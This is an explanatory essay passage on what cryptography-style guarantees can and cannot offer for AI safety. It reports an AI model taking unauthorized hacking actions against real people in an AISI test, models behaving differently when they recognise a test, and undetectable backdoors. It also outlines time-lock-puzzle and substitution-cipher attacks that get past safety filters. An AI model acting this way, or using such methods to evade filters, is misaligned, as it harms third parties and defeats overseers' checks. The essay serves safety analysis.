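The designer of an encryption scheme knows exactly what it does, and the attacker is someone else, but a company that trains an AI doesn't know exactly what it has made, and the AI itself might work against the company. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* quotes Paul Christiano, one of the inventors of the debate method, as saying that any alignment problem is also a security problem.

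A case from July 2026 shows that an AI's own actions can be the threat. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in a simulated network. The testers had left internet access on, as they normally did then, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software or services that the victims rely on.

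They re-created the exercise in simulation to find out why. The model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated people. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. They found similar results with other companies' models. So a guarantee about which actions an AI calls harmful would not guarantee that it avoids them.

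AI models can also behave differently because they recognize a test. Anthropic had investigators review models' behaviour in an audit, using tools that read the models' internal states. In 43 percent of the transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, a judge found that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the blogger cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. Without such an estimate, it is hard to know how far the audit's results apply outside tests.

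If tests were realistic enough, cryptographic reasoning could limit how often an AI that did well in them would misbehave in real situations. Suppose no efficient algorithm could tell test situations from real ones with an advantage above 0.01. An AI that misbehaved in 0.1 percent of tests would misbehave in at most 1.1 percent of real situations. If it misbehaved more often, anyone who could recognize misbehaviour could tell the two kinds of situation apart with a greater advantage than 0.01, by running the AI and checking whether it misbehaved.

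*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes test situations that none of the models tested could reliably tell from real use. This is encouraging, but it covers only those models, and a later model may notice a difference they missed. Even the limit of 0.01 would not rule out an AI that misbehaves only after seeing a signal that appears in one in 10,000 real situations and in no tests.

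Inspecting the model may not close this gap. A 2022 paper by Goldwasser and others, discussed by Aaronson, argues that someone could plant behaviour in certain kinds of machine-learning model that no efficient inspection would find. Aaronson adds that other researchers have found technical problems with the paper, so it is unclear how far the result holds. Another option is to monitor the AI as it works, usually with a second AI that reads its actions and written reasoning. But in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in AISI's tests that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

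Cryptographers, however, have long dealt with adversaries inside a protocol, such as a prover who lies in an interactive proof. In the abstract for a talk, MIT CSAIL's *CSAIL Forum with Shafi Goldwasser* (2025), Goldwasser describes cryptography as having made platforms trustworthy even when worst-case adversaries control them. A guarantee can therefore hold even if an AI works against its users, provided that someone honest can check a precisely stated property of its output. Such an AI does prevent guarantees that depend on its motives, because proving a theorem about those motives would require an algorithm for them, which nobody has.

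### Attacks that always exist

A general-purpose AI may also be unable to meet a guarantee that holds against every adversary. In 2026 Apostol Vassilev of NIST published a proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every possible prompt. According to NIST's announcement that June, the proof builds on the logician Kurt Gödel's theorems about what a finite set of axioms can prove.

A useful guarantee may still be possible even though some prompt will work. Trying every key also breaks any cipher whose key is shorter than the message, but this doesn't matter in practice if the search takes too long. Vassilev's proof gives attackers no method for finding the prompt.

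Ball and colleagues' theorem about weak filters is more worrying because the attack is practical. Companies often put a filter in front of a model to block dangerous requests, and the filter has to be smaller and faster than the model. An attacker can hide a request in a time-lock puzzle, which a computer can open only by repeatedly squaring a number. If the filter can run for one second on each request and the model can take ten, a puzzle that takes five seconds to solve gets past the filter. The attacker can ask for a poem and hide the puzzle in the seed, a random-looking number that some services let users choose to vary the model's answers.

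A cruder version of this attack has already worked. According to Quanta Magazine, researchers wrote forbidden requests in a simple substitution cipher and told Google's Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok how to decode them. The filters missed the requests, and the models answered them. The theorem is only about filters, so it doesn't rule out training a model to refuse such a request after decoding it.

When a definition is impossible to meet, researchers can look for a weaker one, as they did with black-box obfuscation. Vassilev suggests aiming to make new attacks require more resources than attackers have, by constantly searching for weaknesses, fixing them and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. This resembles concrete security, but without a reduction from a hard problem. The only evidence that attacks require that many resources would be that skilled people had failed to find attacks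 that require fewer, which is how people judged ciphers before 1982.

### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The most ambitious plan for positive guarantees is guaranteed safe AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that developers of dangerous systems should have to show that they are safe, as makers of aircraft do, and that tests alone can't show this. They propose three components:

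- **A world model** describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable.
- **A verifier** proves that the AI meets the specification according to the world model, or limits the probability that it doesn't.

The definition of secure encryption needs no model of the world, because it covers only messages and ciphertexts. But whether a self-driving car brakes safely depends on the road, the weather and other people. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that nobody can predict people accurately with a model simple enough to check. They suggest listing everything a person might do and proving that the AI is safe in every case. But if the list includes a pedestrian jumping in front of a fast car, no car can be proved safe, so someone has to decide what to leave out.

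"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything humans might want in every context. The paper's plan doesn't need level 7. Level 3 consists of handwritten rules for limited properties, and engineers already write such rules for robots that must avoid collisions. It is much harder to specify that a chatbot must never give harmful advice, because whether advice does harm depends on countless facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. Requiring only that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful would mean finding out what it believes, which nobody can do reliably.

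One objection is that the world is too complicated to model. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a guarantee can account for errors in the model. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, an AI that is safe according to the model stays safe for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a million, this bound is about 99 percent for 10,000 steps but only 37 percent for a million, so an AI that acts continuously for years would need an extremely accurate model.

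They also argue that if an AI can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. But the AI's model might be one that no human could check, so this doesn't show that the kind of model they need is possible. Their best reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is an advantage, though the assumptions could still be false.

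Of the three components, the verifier has probably benefited most from recent progress, because AI models can now find difficult proofs, such as the refutation of the 3SUM hypothesis. But this ability helps only once someone has supplied a world model and a specification. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) still described developers as unable to guarantee that AI agents will always behave as intended.

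### Properties narrow enough to define

Narrower guarantees are more promising, and some don't require anyone to understand the AI. *Parallels between the AI safety mindset and the security mindset* reports an argument by Christine Peterson and her co-authors that the security of a formally secure system doesn't depend on how intelligent the attacker is. For example, some computers run seL4, a mathematically verified operating-system core, and its theorem would apply to a superintelligent program just as it does to any other. The argument holds for what the theorem covers, but a cleverer attacker might still find a side channel the theorem leaves out, or break a hardness assumption it relies on.

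In AISI's hacking exercise, for example, it would have been useful to guarantee that nothing the model did could affect a computer outside the test network. This is a leakage guarantee, with the outside world in place of an eavesdropper. It would have protected the people the model attacked, whatever the model believed about them, without anyone having to define good behaviour. AISI no longer gives models internet access by default in these tests.

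The same restriction would make an assistant useless for booking a flight. Its developer would have to let some messages out, and could define another narrow property, such as never spending more than the user has approved. This can prevent overspending, but it can't ensure that the assistant books the flight the user would have wanted.
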